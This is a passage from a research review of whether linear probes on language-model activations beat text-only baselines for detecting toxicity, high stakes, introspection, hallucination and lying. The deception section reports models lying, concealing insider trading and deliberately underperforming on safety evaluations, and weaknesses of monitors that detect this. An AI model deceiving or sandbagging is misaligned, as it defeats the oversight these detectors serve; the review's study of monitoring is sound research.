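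*Deep Minds* made its test texts harder in two ways. Removing those with the 50 most predictive words lowered the text classifier's AUROC for toxicity from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe's rose slightly, from 0.951 to 0.969. The text classifier was bound to suffer, since the paper had chosen the words from that classifier's own weights. What is informative is that the probe didn't need them. (The requests in *Structured but Silent* are fairer in this respect, because the paper fixed the set before running any of the classifiers on it.)

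The other change was to choose positive and negative examples with similar vocabularies. On these texts the probe scored higher than the text classifier for toxicity (0.852 against 0.706) and sentiment (0.969 against 0.831). The text classifier still scored higher for jailbreaks (0.828 against 0.778), although the probe was again carried over from another model.

### New datasets

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 messages that GPT-4o had written for invented situations. One high-stakes message asks how a coastal town can stop a factory from dumping waste, and its low-stakes counterpart asks how a teacher can revive interest in a school composting project. In GPT-4o's early attempts, particular words made the stakes too easy to predict, so the team varied the tone, length, language and style. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove the messages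 whose words best predicted the stakes. A bag-of-words classifier still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. Its strongest predictors included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

They then tested on six existing datasets, including doctors' reports, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. The datasets' mean text lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 99 in the synthetic data, and the vocabulary was very different. The score of the probe on Llama-3.3-70B fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test messages to an average of 0.916 on these datasets. The text classifier, which combined TF-IDF with a support vector machine, scored far lower.

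Much of this margin may come from word meanings the language model learned during pretraining. If the training messages never mentioned sepsis, a TF-IDF classifier has no weight for the word, but a probe can use what the model has already learned about sepsis being dangerous. This is a practical advantage, but a probe that has it could still be responding to individual words.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the team deleted "emergency". It also tended to underrate serious situations described with phrases like "minor wound". The bag-of-words classifier had relied on the same words, so the probe could outperform it by a large margin and still depend on them.

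McKenzie and colleagues also tested a stronger text classifier, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to classify the messages from their text alone. On average, it did at least as well as the probe. The probe's advantage is that it needs very little computation once the larger model has processed the conversation, which may be all that matters to someone choosing a monitor. But the fine-tuned model is the more relevant comparison for testing whether the activations contain something that a reader of the text could not find.

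Tsatsos's second test had a different outcome. OR-Bench contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 that its moderation system judged toxic. Tsatsos applied the classifiers trained on XSTest to both groups. The data was new and the wording misleading, so one might expect a wide margin. Instead, three of the four margins shrank:

| Base model | Margin on XSTest | Margin on OR-Bench |
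|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which come from automatic moderation, but many labels would have to be wrong to explain why the probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

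### Why the margin changes

The margin depends on how often the text classifier is wrong as well as on how good the probe is. Suppose that the text classifier gets a share *c* of the test examples right, and that the probe gets all of those right too, plus a share *q* of the others. Then

margin = (1 − c) × q

If the probe corrects half of the text classifier's errors (*q* = 1/2), its margin is 1.5 points when the classifier's accuracy is 97% and 20 points when it is 60%.

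A wider margin can therefore go with a weaker probe, as it did in *Structured but Silent*. When all three predictions had to be correct, the best text classifier was wrong on 14.0% of ordinary requests and the probe on 6.0%, a reduction of 57%. On misleading requests, errors fell from 61.4% to 39.5%, a reduction of 36%. The margin still nearly tripled, from 8.0 to 21.9 percentage points, because the text classifier did so badly. Misleading data is still the better test, since it has more examples on which the two methods can differ. The text classifier also made more errors on OR-Bench than on XSTest, but most of the probes corrected a smaller share of them.

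The number of labelled examples matters too. In *Deep Minds*, the text classifier for toxicity improved steadily with more labels:

| Labelled examples | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| All | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

Only about 38 of the 500 toxicity examples were toxic, so a text classifier had few examples from which to learn abusive vocabulary. The margin between a probe and a text classifier on toxicity would be more than twice as large with 500 labels as with the full set of about 5,000.

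The paper contrasts these figures with its own probes, which needed no labels for the new model. This comparison is less favourable to probes than it looks. The paper used labels to train the probes on the original model, and those labels describe texts, so they are equally valid for any model. A text classifier trained on them could be used unchanged with a new model, without any transfer.

Two of the studies include controls that help separate the effect of vocabulary from that of processing whole sentences. *Structured but Silent* included a classifier based on E5, a separate pretrained model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Although E5 encodes word meanings, it did no better overall on the misleading requests than character and word sequences. *From Encoding to Generation* trained a probe on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model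 combines it with its neighbours. This probe classified 54.5% of the emotions correctly, almost the same as TF-IDF, while a probe on layer 11 classified 63.6% correctly. For emotions, the nine-point margin seems to come from how the model processes words in context. A shuffled-label control scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Whether a small margin proves extra structure

Baez and colleagues accept that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features. But they argue from their margins of 0.01 to 0.08 that the probes, particularly in Llama, "must worst-case capture some minimal additional structure" that the text alone does not provide. Such small margins may not establish this, for several reasons.

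The margins of 0.01 and 0.02 for Gemma could be due to chance. Each trial tested the classifiers on about 100 conversations. With 50 of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03 near 0.9 and about 0.014 near 0.98. Averaging over five trials and testing both classifiers on similar examples reduce the noise, but the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference. The margin of 0.08 for opinions in Llama is much less likely to be chance.

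The two classifiers also had different inputs. TF-IDF used only the assistant's shortened final reply. The probe used activations from the end of the whole conversation, so it could also draw on the user's claim and the assistant's first answer. If Llama gives in more readily on questions of taste than on politics, for example, the topic would help predict the label, and the probe could use it even when the shortened reply no longer mentioned it. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the full conversation would have been a fairer control.

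Comparing the margins between models is difficult as well, because AUROC is compressed near its maximum. Tsatsos converts it into the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations:

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the formula assumes that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. For the factual conversations, the formula gives an increase in separation from 2.66 to 2.90 for Gemma and from 1.66 to 1.90 for Llama. Gemma's AUROC margin of 0.01 and Llama's of 0.03 therefore correspond to about the same gain in separation, though both gains are rough because the paper rounds its AUROCs to two decimals. For opinions, the gains are 0.19 for Gemma and 0.58 for Llama, so only the opinion data support the claim that Llama's activations add more than Gemma's.

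Even if a probe outperforms a word-count classifier by well more than noise on equal inputs, the difference could arise because activations capture word order, or the similar meanings of phrases such as "fair enough" and "I stand corrected". Conditional probing would measure more directly what the activations add to the word counts. Researchers would also need a stronger text classifier, such as a fine-tuned language model given the whole conversation, to test whether the activations add anything beyond a better reading of the reply.

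## Self-knowledge and hallucination

Some researchers claim that a language model can report on its own internal states, and others claim that its activations show, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. An alternative explanation for both claims is that the question alone may be enough to predict the label. For detectors that run after the model has answered, the length of the answer may be enough to predict it.

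In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a model's report about itself as evidence of introspection only if the report depends on something in the model's internal state that nobody could recover from the input. They call this requirement privileged access.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

One of the re-examined experiments comes from Ji-An and colleagues (2025). It uses short first-person sentences, some of which describe an ethical violation, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. The experimenters train a probe to detect violations and label each sentence high or low based on the probe's score. In a fresh run, the model reads up to 499 labeled sentences and predicts the label of a new one. Because the labels come from the model's own activations, success looks like self-knowledge.

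But a probe trained to detect violations gives high scores mostly to sentences that describe violations, so the model can learn the pattern from the examples as an ordinary classification task. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still computes a score for every sentence from the activations, but the score no longer corresponds to anything a reader would notice. Llama-3.1-8B had predicted the original labels well above chance, but its accuracy on the new ones fell to about that of always guessing the more common label.

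However, an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from so few examples. Each layer of this model has 4,096 activations, so 499 labelled sentences are consistent with many different directions, and even a classifier with direct access to the activations might do badly. Singh and colleagues answered much of this objection by repeating the test on a Qwen model whose longer context had room for more examples than a layer has activations. Accuracy was low there too. A model might still have access to the states that matter for its behavior and not to random combinations of them, much as people can report being angry but not how a random set of their neurons is firing. The collapse in accuracy shows that the original result didn't require privileged access, but it doesn't show that the model has none.

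In a second version, the labels come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average of the sentence's input embeddings, the token representations before the first layer. With the same number of examples, the classifier's predictions were as good as or better than the model's predictions about itself.

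They used a similar control on work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who studied conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt tells it. For example, a prompt cites an encyclopedia as saying that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, then asks who makes it. Nissan is the "base" answer and Fiat the "counter" answer. A measure called Belief Dominance tracks how strongly each is present in the activations. The experimenters take the activations from one layer at one step of the model's reply, insert them into a second run in place of the "x" in "I will tell you about x", and check whether the model then names the answer. Belief Dominance is the share of all layers and steps for which it does:

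BD(answer) = (layer-and-step pairs that produce the answer) / (all layer-and-step pairs)

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the values into three levels, and the model received 30 examples before predicting the level for new prompts. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the input embeddings of two names in the prompt. The table gives the share of levels that the model and the classifiers each predicted correctly.

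| Test set | Predictor | Llama-3-70B, base | Llama-3-70B, counter | Gemma-3-27B, base | Gemma-3-27B, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of levels | the model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| | subject and counter names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | base and counter names | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Levels equally common | guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | the model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
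| | subject and counter names | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | base and counter names | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The table shows that two names are enough for a classifier to reach the model's accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up how common each name is. The classifiers trained on 450 prompts and the model had only 30, so the table doesn't show that the classifiers make better use of the same evidence. All the scores are fairly low, and the names leave about half of the levels unexplained, so a model with real access to its own states would have plenty of room to do better.

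### Why input embeddings are a stronger control

An average of input embeddings is closely related to a bag-of-words. Suppose that a text has n tokens, that token v occurs c_v times, and that its embedding is e_v. A linear classifier with weights u then computes

u · (average embedding) = sum over v of (c_v / n) × (u · e_v)

This is a word-count classifier in which each token's weight must equal u · e_v. An ordinary bag-of-words classifier has no such constraint, so with unlimited data it would do at least as well.

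With a few hundred examples, the restriction helps because it gives tokens with similar embeddings similar weights, even tokens that never occurred in training. On the Belief Dominance prompts, where many test names never occur in training, a word-count baseline would probably do little better than guessing. A researcher who ran only that baseline could have mistaken the model's 47% for introspection.

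Averaged embeddings ignore word order, but they do carry some of what the model learned in pretraining, so a tie with an embedding classifier doesn't rule out that the model knows a good deal about Fiat. The tie does weaken the claim that the model must have used the states it computed while reading the prompt.

### Detecting an injected concept

Some tests are designed to require privileged access. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". The prompt did not reveal which trials included an injection. Claude models sometimes detected the injection, and they rarely reported one when there was none.

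Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass by noticing that something is odd, even if it can't tell a change in its activations from any other oddity. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of those with a real injection, and 48.5% of those with only the strange prompt.

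They then let models answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With one of two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B chose "injection" on 40% of the trials with a real injection and on 17% of those with a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, on the injection trials, the model chose the prompt manipulation answer almost as often (38%). Their judgment seems slightly harsh, since the difference between 40% and 17% suggests that the model's answers carry some information about the source. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and the 40% comes from the layer and injection strength that gave the best result.

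A model that passed this test might still not be introspecting in their sense, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold would also pass. They therefore also require the model to represent its own states as states, but acknowledge that they have no direct test for this.

### Separating the date from what the model knows

Probing for knowledge doesn't depend on self-reports, but the question can still reveal the label. Many test sets combine well-known older facts with events from after the model's training cutoff. The model's errors on these sets are almost all about recent events, so a probe can succeed by detecting the year in the question.

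Kazei built ConfabQA to separate the two. It has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff and 488 concern events after it. The other 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. These facts were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones.

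The design works for Qwen. A rule that predicts a correct answer whenever the question predates the cutoff is right 68.0% of the time, less often than always predicting a wrong answer (70.0%). The design doesn't work for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered about 75% of the obscure questions correctly but only one of the 488 recent ones. The same date rule is right 92.6% of the time for Llama, and Kazei's probe is right 94.3% of the time. Which questions are obscure depends on the model, so a fixed set of questions can't remove the confound for every model.

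Kazei compared each probe with four baselines, all logistic regressions:

- TF-IDF on the question's words and two-word sequences.
- Eight numbers computed from the question, including its length, the year it mentions, and its counts of capitalized words and commas.
- The same numbers plus the subject area.
- All of these plus the question's category: well-known, obscure or recent.

The last baseline is unusually strict, because the category is the benchmark's own estimate of difficulty and doesn't appear in the question. In the table, a confabulation is a confident wrong answer given in place of a refusal. The margins are calculated from unrounded scores.

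| What the probe predicts | Model | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or not | Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 88.0% | 89.7% | 1.7 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.8% | 94.3% | 2.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation | Qwen3-1.7B | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |

Qwen's correctness probe beats the majority guess by 12.4 points, the better of the two text-only baselines by 5.1, and the baseline with the category by 2.4. The 2.4-point margin is within the noise between test folds, and choosing the best of 29 layers adds about 0.6 points to the probe's score by chance. On the obscure questions alone, the probe scored 80.5% and the best baseline 83.0%. Qwen's activations just before it answers therefore reveal little about whether it will be right, beyond roughly how hard the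 question is.

### What the refusal probe reads

The margins for refusal are much larger, but they may have little to do with self-knowledge. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with the same phrase about its knowledge cutoff, which begins "As of". The probe works best on the model's last layer at the end of the prompt, one step before the first word of the reply. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for each token in the vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", including Chinese ones.

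A steering experiment supports this reading. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its activations along the probe's direction. When the push was about as large as the activations themselves, 97% of the new answers opened with a typical refusal word, but only 30% were refusals. In the others, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and gave an answer anyway. Simply forcing the reply to begin with "As" produced refusals 37% of the time.

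The 7.4 points therefore show mainly that the activations contain the model's next word, as any language model's do at that point. A classifier given the first word of the reply would be a useful additional baseline. In Gemma, the probe worked best at layer 19, some way before the output, so the next word explains the result less fully there.

The refusal margin also depends on who labels the answers. The original labels came from Qwen3-1.7B itself. When Kazei replaced them with labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the refusal margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

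### Llama on other questions

Llama's results were very different on PopQA and TriviaQA, two older collections of factual questions. Kazei drew samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. For Llama, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen.

Refusals counted as incorrect, and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, so the probe might have been detecting refusals. Most of the margin remained when Kazei left them out:

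| Questions | Model | Examples | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 710 | 75.9% | 79.2% | 3.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 204 | 61.6% | 82.4% | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 800 | 60.0% | 69.4% | 9.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 358 | 56.5% | 74.2% | 17.7 |

Kazei concludes that Llama's activations contain richer information about correctness, but the two probes are almost equally accurate on PopQA. Their margins over the baselines differ by 17.5 points, and 14.3 of those come from the difference between the baselines. Kazei argues that the baseline can't explain the gap because Llama's is lower, but a lower baseline widens the margin.

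The text classifier had fewer training examples for Llama, which may have hurt it, but this is probably not the main reason for Llama's larger margin. A larger Qwen model with about as few examples had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. The wording of a PopQA question seems to predict fairly well whether Qwen will answer it correctly, but not whether Llama will.

Better evidence for Llama comes from training a probe on one of ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA and testing it on another. Llama's probes kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the most common label, while Qwen's and Gemma's fell below that baseline on average. A cue specific to one dataset's wording would not transfer like this. But refusals counted as incorrect in this test, and Llama refuses often on all three datasets, so its probes may transfer partly because they detect upcoming refusals.

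### Three measures of length

A detector that runs after the model has answered can also use the answer. In HaluEval, hallucinated answers were much longer than accurate ones, but the benchmark supplied those answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether length also reveals errors in models' own answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

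The study tried three measures: the length of a single answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their lengths. The table compares them with established detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Length-normalized entropy also measures uncertainty from sampled answers, but doesn't group them by meaning. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how varied the model's activations are. The scores are mean AUROCs with five example answers in the prompt.

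| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

*The Illusion of Progress* describes length as rivalling sophisticated hallucination detectors. Raw length roughly does so on Mistral, but on Llama it trails the best detector by 0.113. The best of the three length measures comes within 0.033 of the best detector on Llama and 0.019 on Mistral, but which measure is best depends on the model, so someone choosing in advance might have picked the wrong one. Semantic entropy beat all three length measures on both models. Without example answers in the prompt, its lead over the best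 length measure grew to 0.080 on Llama and 0.067 on Mistral.

The standard deviation of answer length is also less shallow than it looks. It needs ten samples, as semantic entropy does here, and an unsure model will tend to give different answers with different lengths. Its success on Llama may reflect the same uncertainty that semantic entropy measures, but more crudely.

Refusals may explain part of the result for raw length. On two of the three question sets, they made up about 27% of Llama's supposed hallucinations, and a sentence declining to answer is usually longer than a name or a date. They can't explain Mistral's result, because the model refused only 11 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions and length still scored 0.729 there.

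### When the labels depend on length

Many studies of hallucination detectors have used ROUGE-L instead of a judge to decide which answers are wrong. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision, P) and by the length of the reference (recall, R), then combines them:

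F = 2PR / (P + R)

Studies commonly label an answer a hallucination if its F score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is the single word "1813" and a correct answer of n words contains it. Then precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so F = 2 / (n + 1), which is below 0.3 for every answer of six words or more. A correct twelve-word sentence about when *Pride and Prejudice* appeared scores 0.15 and is labeled a hallucination.

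Labels like these favour any detector whose score rises with length. The effect was largest for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, when the prompt included no example answers. GPT-4o-mini judged 39.0% of the answers correct and ROUGE-L only 7.8%. The AUROCs changed accordingly:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
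| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Of these five detectors, length scores highest with ROUGE-L's labels, while semantic entropy moves from last to first when the judge provides the labels instead. Eigenscore and effective rank, whose scores drop sharply with the judge's labels, correlate with answer length at 0.89 and 0.80 for Mistral. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's score falls by 45.9%, but that figure divides the drop by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.

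Some detectors are tied to length by their own formula. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, mention that answer length correlates with hallucination. Their detector uses the model's uncertainty at each token, h, and a reference distribution F₀ of such values from accurate answers:

score = √(F₀(mean h) × F₀(maximum h))

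A higher score means that a hallucination is more likely, but part of the score depends on the maximum token uncertainty, which tends to be higher in longer answers. If the uncertainties in an accurate answer are independent draws from F₀, as the theory behind the detector assumes, then F₀(maximum h) averages m / (m + 1) for an answer of m tokens. That is 0.75 for three tokens and 0.97 for thirty, even though both answers are accurate. It is therefore particularly important to compare such a detector with a length baseline on the same answers.

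### Testing within length bands

Another way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, did this for tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to act. A tool call contains a hallucination if, for example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the agent books one for a date it made up. Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of trained weights added to the agent's own model. They compared it with a separate model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same labels, that judges the text.

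| Characters in the call | Share hallucinated | Latent Critic, AUROC | Text judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 60.8% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58.4% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Longer calls contain more hallucinations, so length is a cue in this data, but the detector does about equally well in every length band. The four bands have equal numbers of calls, so we can use the second column to estimate how well a detector would do if it used only a call's band. Its AUROC would be roughly 0.59, which is too low for length to explain scores above 0.95.

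Ruling out length doesn't establish Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's view that the detector reads the agent's own uncertainty. The added weights process the whole conversation, so training could have taught them to check the call against what the user said, as the text judge does. A linear probe on the agent's unmodified activations better shows what the agent registers without the added weights. It scored 0.782 on tasks like those in training and 0.616 on a new collection of tools. A baseline that only checks whether the values in the call appear in the conversation scored 0.670 and 0.731, respectively.

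## Deception detection

A hallucination and a lie can be the same false sentence. The difference is that a liar believes the statement to be false, so a lie detector needs training examples in which a model knew better. Language models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers make them do it. They instruct a model to deceive, give it a character with a motive, or train it to keep a secret. Each method tends to leave traces in the text. The prompt may mention deception, the lies may concentrate on a few topics, or they may all be worded as denials. (Sycophancy probes face a similar problem, since giving in to a user has a vocabulary of its own.)

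In one test from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models, a model says whether it knows how to carry out a dangerous task, and the lie is always to deny knowing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied a linear probe trained on other lies to this test. Its AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, which means it usually rated truthful replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on half of this test's own data reached about 0.95 on the other half, but a classifier that only recognized denials might do just as well.

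### Instructions to lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consists of responses to short role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

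The team also gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked it whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, even though the team had spent more effort improving the probe. GPT-4o is not a shallow baseline, but its success shows that the text of these transcripts was enough to identify most of the lies. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that activations reveal lies a careful reader would miss.

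The probe also gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to conversations about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned that the probe may partly detect text *about* deception, whether or not anyone is lying. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat would probably flag a larger share of honest replies in a conversation about fraud. The team called the probes promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

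The design of the instruction data makes this suspicion plausible. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each fact appears twice, once after a prompt to "pretend you are an honest person" and once after the same prompt with "deceptive" instead of "honest". The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. It never sees the statement's last five tokens, so it might see only "The blue whale is the". A text classifier given just these truncated statements would have to guess, because they are the same in both classes. If it also saw the prompt, it could separate the classes by whether the prompt contained "honest" or "deceptive".

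Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the facts for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, not the content of the statements. The results would fit equally well if each probe had learned the wording its prompts use for dishonesty.

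With the original prompts, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one of them, where models are pressured to deny facts they know, it scored 0.374. Prompts about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697. By contrast, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan's team takes this as a sign that there are several kinds of deception, each needing its own probe. It could also mean that each dataset has its own artifacts. A word classifier trained separately on each dataset would help to decide between these explanations.

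### Werewolf players who are not lying

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the rest try to identify them through discussion. It looks like a natural source of deceptive text because wolves have to hide their role. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang et al., 2026) collected 5,404 public speeches from 150 games played in Chinese by 12 language models. A classifier using character TF-IDF told wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy.

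They then ran the same classifier on a comparison without wolves. Some players on the villagers' side have special roles, such as the seer, who learns one player's loyalty each night. These players have the same objective as the villagers, but the classifier separated them from villagers slightly better than it had separated wolves from villagers. The table adds the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, calculated from the number of speeches.

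| Groups to separate | Larger group | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and everybody else | 65.9% | 85.7% |
| Wolves and ordinary villagers | 50.7% | 88.1% |
| Special good roles and ordinary villagers | 50.3% | 89.8% |

Players with different roles talk about different things. A seer reports the results of inspections, and a wolf pretending to be a seer reports invented ones. The classifier can succeed by recognizing these topics, so Cui and colleagues don't treat its accuracy as evidence that it detects deception. They also point out that their labels don't identify lies, since a wolf can state facts and a villager can be wrong.

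The accuracies are probably also too high. The team split the data by speech, so speeches from the same game could be in both the training and the test data. In a separate analysis, classifiers trained on one model's speeches classified 95.9% of those same speeches correctly, but 52.7% of speeches by other models. These classifiers had mostly learned patterns specific to one model's way of playing.

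A single word can also produce an apparent psychological difference. Wolves scored higher than villagers on emotional language, measured with a dictionary of 13 intensifying words. Removing *tai* ("too") from the dictionary cut the gap from 0.139 to 0.002 hits per 100 tokens. One wolf had used the word to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence rather than an expression of emotion.

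### Both answers under one prompt

To build the persona data in which the prompt alone predicts the label, von Klinski and colleagues asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once under the default prompt for a helpful assistant and once under a prompt for one of 15 characters who believe the opposite, such as an astrologer, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The first author checked the resulting 8,916 responses by hand.

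They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when it fits the character the model is playing. This use of the word is debatable, since an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying. They use it because the user receives the same false claim whatever the model's motive.

To control for the prompt, the team puts both answers after the same character prompt. For example, a model told to be a staunch conspiracy theorist is shown answering either that the Moon landing was real or that the government faked it. The probe has to tell these answers apart without help from the prompt.

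The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC well below 0.5 means a probe systematically rates false answers as more honest than true ones. The last three columns show further tests, explained below. Three of the probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: those trained on honest or dishonest instructions, on role-play, and on the question "Are you being deceptive?".

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
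|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
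| Instructed answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski's team | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

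The size of the drop from separate prompts to a shared one closely tracks the probes' training data. Four of the probes were trained on prompts that told the model whether to lie or gave it a reason to. On Llama and two Gemma models, all 12 of their scores fell, by between 0.10 and 0.83. Three other probes were trained on data in which the prompt gives no hint of the label, and eight of their nine scores changed by less than 0.07. The exception was the probe trained on statements in a chat, whose score fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4. The difference between the two groups is good evidence that the first had partly learned to recognize the prompt.

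Scores may also have dropped because the control attributes words to the model that it would not have chosen. To check, von Klinski's team placed both answers under the *assistant's* prompt, which makes the false answers the unnatural ones. The ten probes' mean score was 0.798, versus 0.676 under the character's prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Unnatural text alone therefore can't explain the failures.

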